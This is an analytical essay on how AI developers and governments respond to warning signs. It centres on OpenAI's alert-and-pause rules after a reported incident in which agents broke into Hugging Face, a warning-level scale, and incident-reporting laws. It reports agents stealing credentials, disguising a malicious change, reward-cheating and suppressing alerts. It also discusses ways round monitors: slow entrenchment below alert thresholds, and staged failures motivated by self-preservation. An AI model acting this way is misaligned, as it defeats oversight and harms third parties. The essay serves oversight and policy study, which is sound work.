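Under OpenAI's new rules, staff no longer need to prove that an alert is real before they pause AI. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes detectors that continuously check a model's internal activity and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of the system finding a concern. Staff are paged at any hour for the most severe alerts, such as a likely breach of a critical security boundary. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

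This would probably have stopped the test on 27 June if the system had rated the alert as severe, because the alert was true and staff could not have shown otherwise.

Up to an hour can pass between the system finding a concern and the pause, even when everyone follows the rules. In that hour, agents working at the pace of the July attack could take more than 160 actions. A page has no effect if nobody answers it, and when OpenAI published its technical report in August, it was still building a way to end tests automatically in that case. It was also still working out which behaviours should trigger which response, and who could approve a restart. Restarts matter because agents reached the internet again within two days of the July rebuild.

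The required monitoring covers training and tests that involve tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, and all tool use for Astra-class models. OpenAI wants to extend it to every model connected to tools, but until it does, a weaker model could create an account without this monitoring.

These rules are poorly suited to slow entrenchment. An agent that gradually sets aside computing time may never breach a critical boundary, so it may never trigger the 30-minute deadline. If an agent suppressed the alerts, as one did in October, staff wouldn't be paged and so couldn't respond.

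False alarms could weaken the rules over time. Suppose a company gets 60 severe alerts a month, all false, and staff can prove 90% of them false in time. The company would still have to pause work unnecessarily six times a month. Managers would be tempted to classify fewer alerts as severe, or to accept weaker proof. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors, so it already has reasons to economise on monitoring.

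### Reading the warning levels

A company could also decide in advance how strongly to respond to different kinds of evidence. The Institute for Security and Technology's scale, which Tkeshelashvili and colleagues designed mainly for policymakers, has a normal state and five warning levels.

| Level | What people have observed |
|---|---|
| 0 | No indicators in research, testing or real use |
| 1 | Indicators only in research or controlled tests |
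| 2 | Isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings that point to the same indicator |
| 3 | Several incidents in real use that show a consistent pattern |
| 4 | Widespread incidents in real use; three or more indicators in one case; strategic concealment; measurable harm |
| 5 | Controls have failed, corrections don't work, and people have few ways to contain large-scale harm |

The seven indicators are scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preservation, unauthorised acquisition of resources, gradual drift, and goal misgeneralisation, in which a model competently pursues an unintended goal that worked in training.

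By 27 June, everything OpenAI's on-call staff had seen was inside a research environment, which suggests level 1. By 20 July, the company knew that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Investigators later established at least three indicators: the agents had taken passwords and administrator rights, one had described a malicious change as diagnostics, and many were cheating in ways that training had rewarded. There was also measurable harm to another company, so the case had most of the signs of level 4.

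Level 4 seems the most sensible reading, since the harm had reached people who had nothing to do with the test the agents were taking. The institute's reversibility criterion points to level 3, because OpenAI could still remove its agents. Someone could even argue for level 1, because the agents were being tested the whole time.

But then the case would have jumped from level 1 to level 4 in just over three weeks, leaving little time for a gradual response. The scale would have given an earlier warning if it had treated a test as real use once agents reached the internet, which OpenAI staff had seen happen in late May. A developer would also need to attach an action to each level, so that staff didn't have to argue about both the level and the response.

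### Who has to be told

Outsiders can press a developer to act only if they learn about an incident. Transformer describes three US state laws on advanced AI, of which only California's SB 53 was in effect in 2026. That law requires the largest developers to report on the risks of using models internally, normally every three months. The reports are private, the law sets no minimum standard for them, and a single state adviser reviews them. California can't order a company to change anything based on a report.

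SB 53 also has rules for reporting incidents, but the Hugging Face break-in apparently didn't qualify under them or under the laws in New York and Illinois. Mackenzie Arnold, quoted in Transformer, complained that lawmakers had set the threshold so high that "almost nothing qualifies".

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* notes that this duty begins when a developer places a model on the market, which OpenAI never did with its research model. The duty might still apply to GPT-5.6 Sol's smaller part in the attack.

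*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 20 passed or proposed legal texts in the United States and the EU. It found that in most of them, "deploying" a model could be read to cover more than public or commercial release, and that some explicitly include internal use. But a developer deciding whether to report an embarrassing incident has little reason to choose the broader reading.

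Reporting rules that apply only after actual harm are especially unsuited to entrenchment. If people find an AI's hidden account and close it in time, there may be no harm to report, and other developers won't learn what to look for. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) points out that AI reporting rules differ on whether near misses count, whereas international aviation rules require investigations of near misses without assigning blame. EU rules for financial companies also count related incidents together if they have the same root cause. A similar rule for AI might have connected the probing of Hugging Face in May with the break-in two months later.

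Governments can move quickly when they recognise the danger. The United States imposed export controls on Anthropic's models because of a jailbreak, a trick that gets a model to ignore its restrictions. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the models returned on 1 July with a filter that blocked the jailbreak in over 99% of cases. That danger came from people misusing a model, but states also acted after agents broke into companies on their own. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI, and 15 states told it to preserve documents. *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) describes growing efforts in Congress to introduce an "AI Kill Switch" bill.

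In December 2026 Reuters reported, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. Both deadlines follow from the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments signed on 29 September.

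Outside auditors could look through a company's old alerts and check whether staff were right to dismiss them. Illinois will not require audits until 2028, and those will check whether a company follows its own safety plan, not whether the plan is any good. The White House's auditors could do more if the new standards are strict and cover models that a company never releases. For now the commitments are voluntary, the companies hire their own auditors, and the auditors are due a month before the standards.

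### Warnings that help, fade or mislead

People who hope for warning shots can point to a lot of activity after July. OpenAI paused training and rewrote its rules. The White House accord came ten weeks after the company disclosed the break-in, though the disclosure may not have led to the accord. Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* describes an open letter calling for control over the pace of AI development. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said companies and countries should start building tools to coordinate that pace.

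Sceptics reply that a warning incident helps only if it comes early enough, people blame AI for it, and they respond by restraining AI rather than by buying more of it for protection. The July break-in met the first two conditions, but the third is doubtful. OpenAI expects AI models to do most security work soon, including defending against other models. That might be sensible, but it also gives developers a reason to keep building more capable models.

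Warnings can also become routine. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) takes its title from the idea, used in the study of dangerous industries, that people who break a safety rule without causing a disaster gradually stop treating it as a rule. OpenAI's staff let the tests continue after the signs in May and June, though their faster response on 19 July suggests that the habit isn't inevitable. But if incidents keep ending with an apology and a patch, the next one could seem normal.

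The AI safety researcher Simon Lermen raises the possibility that an AI could stage a failure. It might attempt an obvious takeover, then stop whenever developers add a particular instruction, so that they conclude the instruction works and rely on it when they build a more capable model. Or an AI that had already copied itself elsewhere might fail on purpose so that developers would pause their other projects, leaving it with fewer rivals.

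Nobody has shown that an AI has staged a failure, and doing so would be risky. Suppose a staged failure cuts an AI's chance of surviving unchanged from 50% to 10%, because developers withdraw models that misbehave. By the earlier formula, the AI would lose four fifths of the value of waiting if it had no like-minded successor, but only about a quarter if it had a 50% chance of one. Staged failures are therefore most plausible from an AI that expects its aims to outlast it or already has a copy elsewhere.

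Developers can guard against this by not letting the behaviour of the AI that failed determine which safeguards seem to work. They could replace the instruction with a meaningless one and see whether the misbehaviour stops anyway. An AI that noticed the switch could still fool them, so they should also have people and unrelated models try as hard as they can to defeat the safeguard. Those attackers would have much less reason to lose on purpose.
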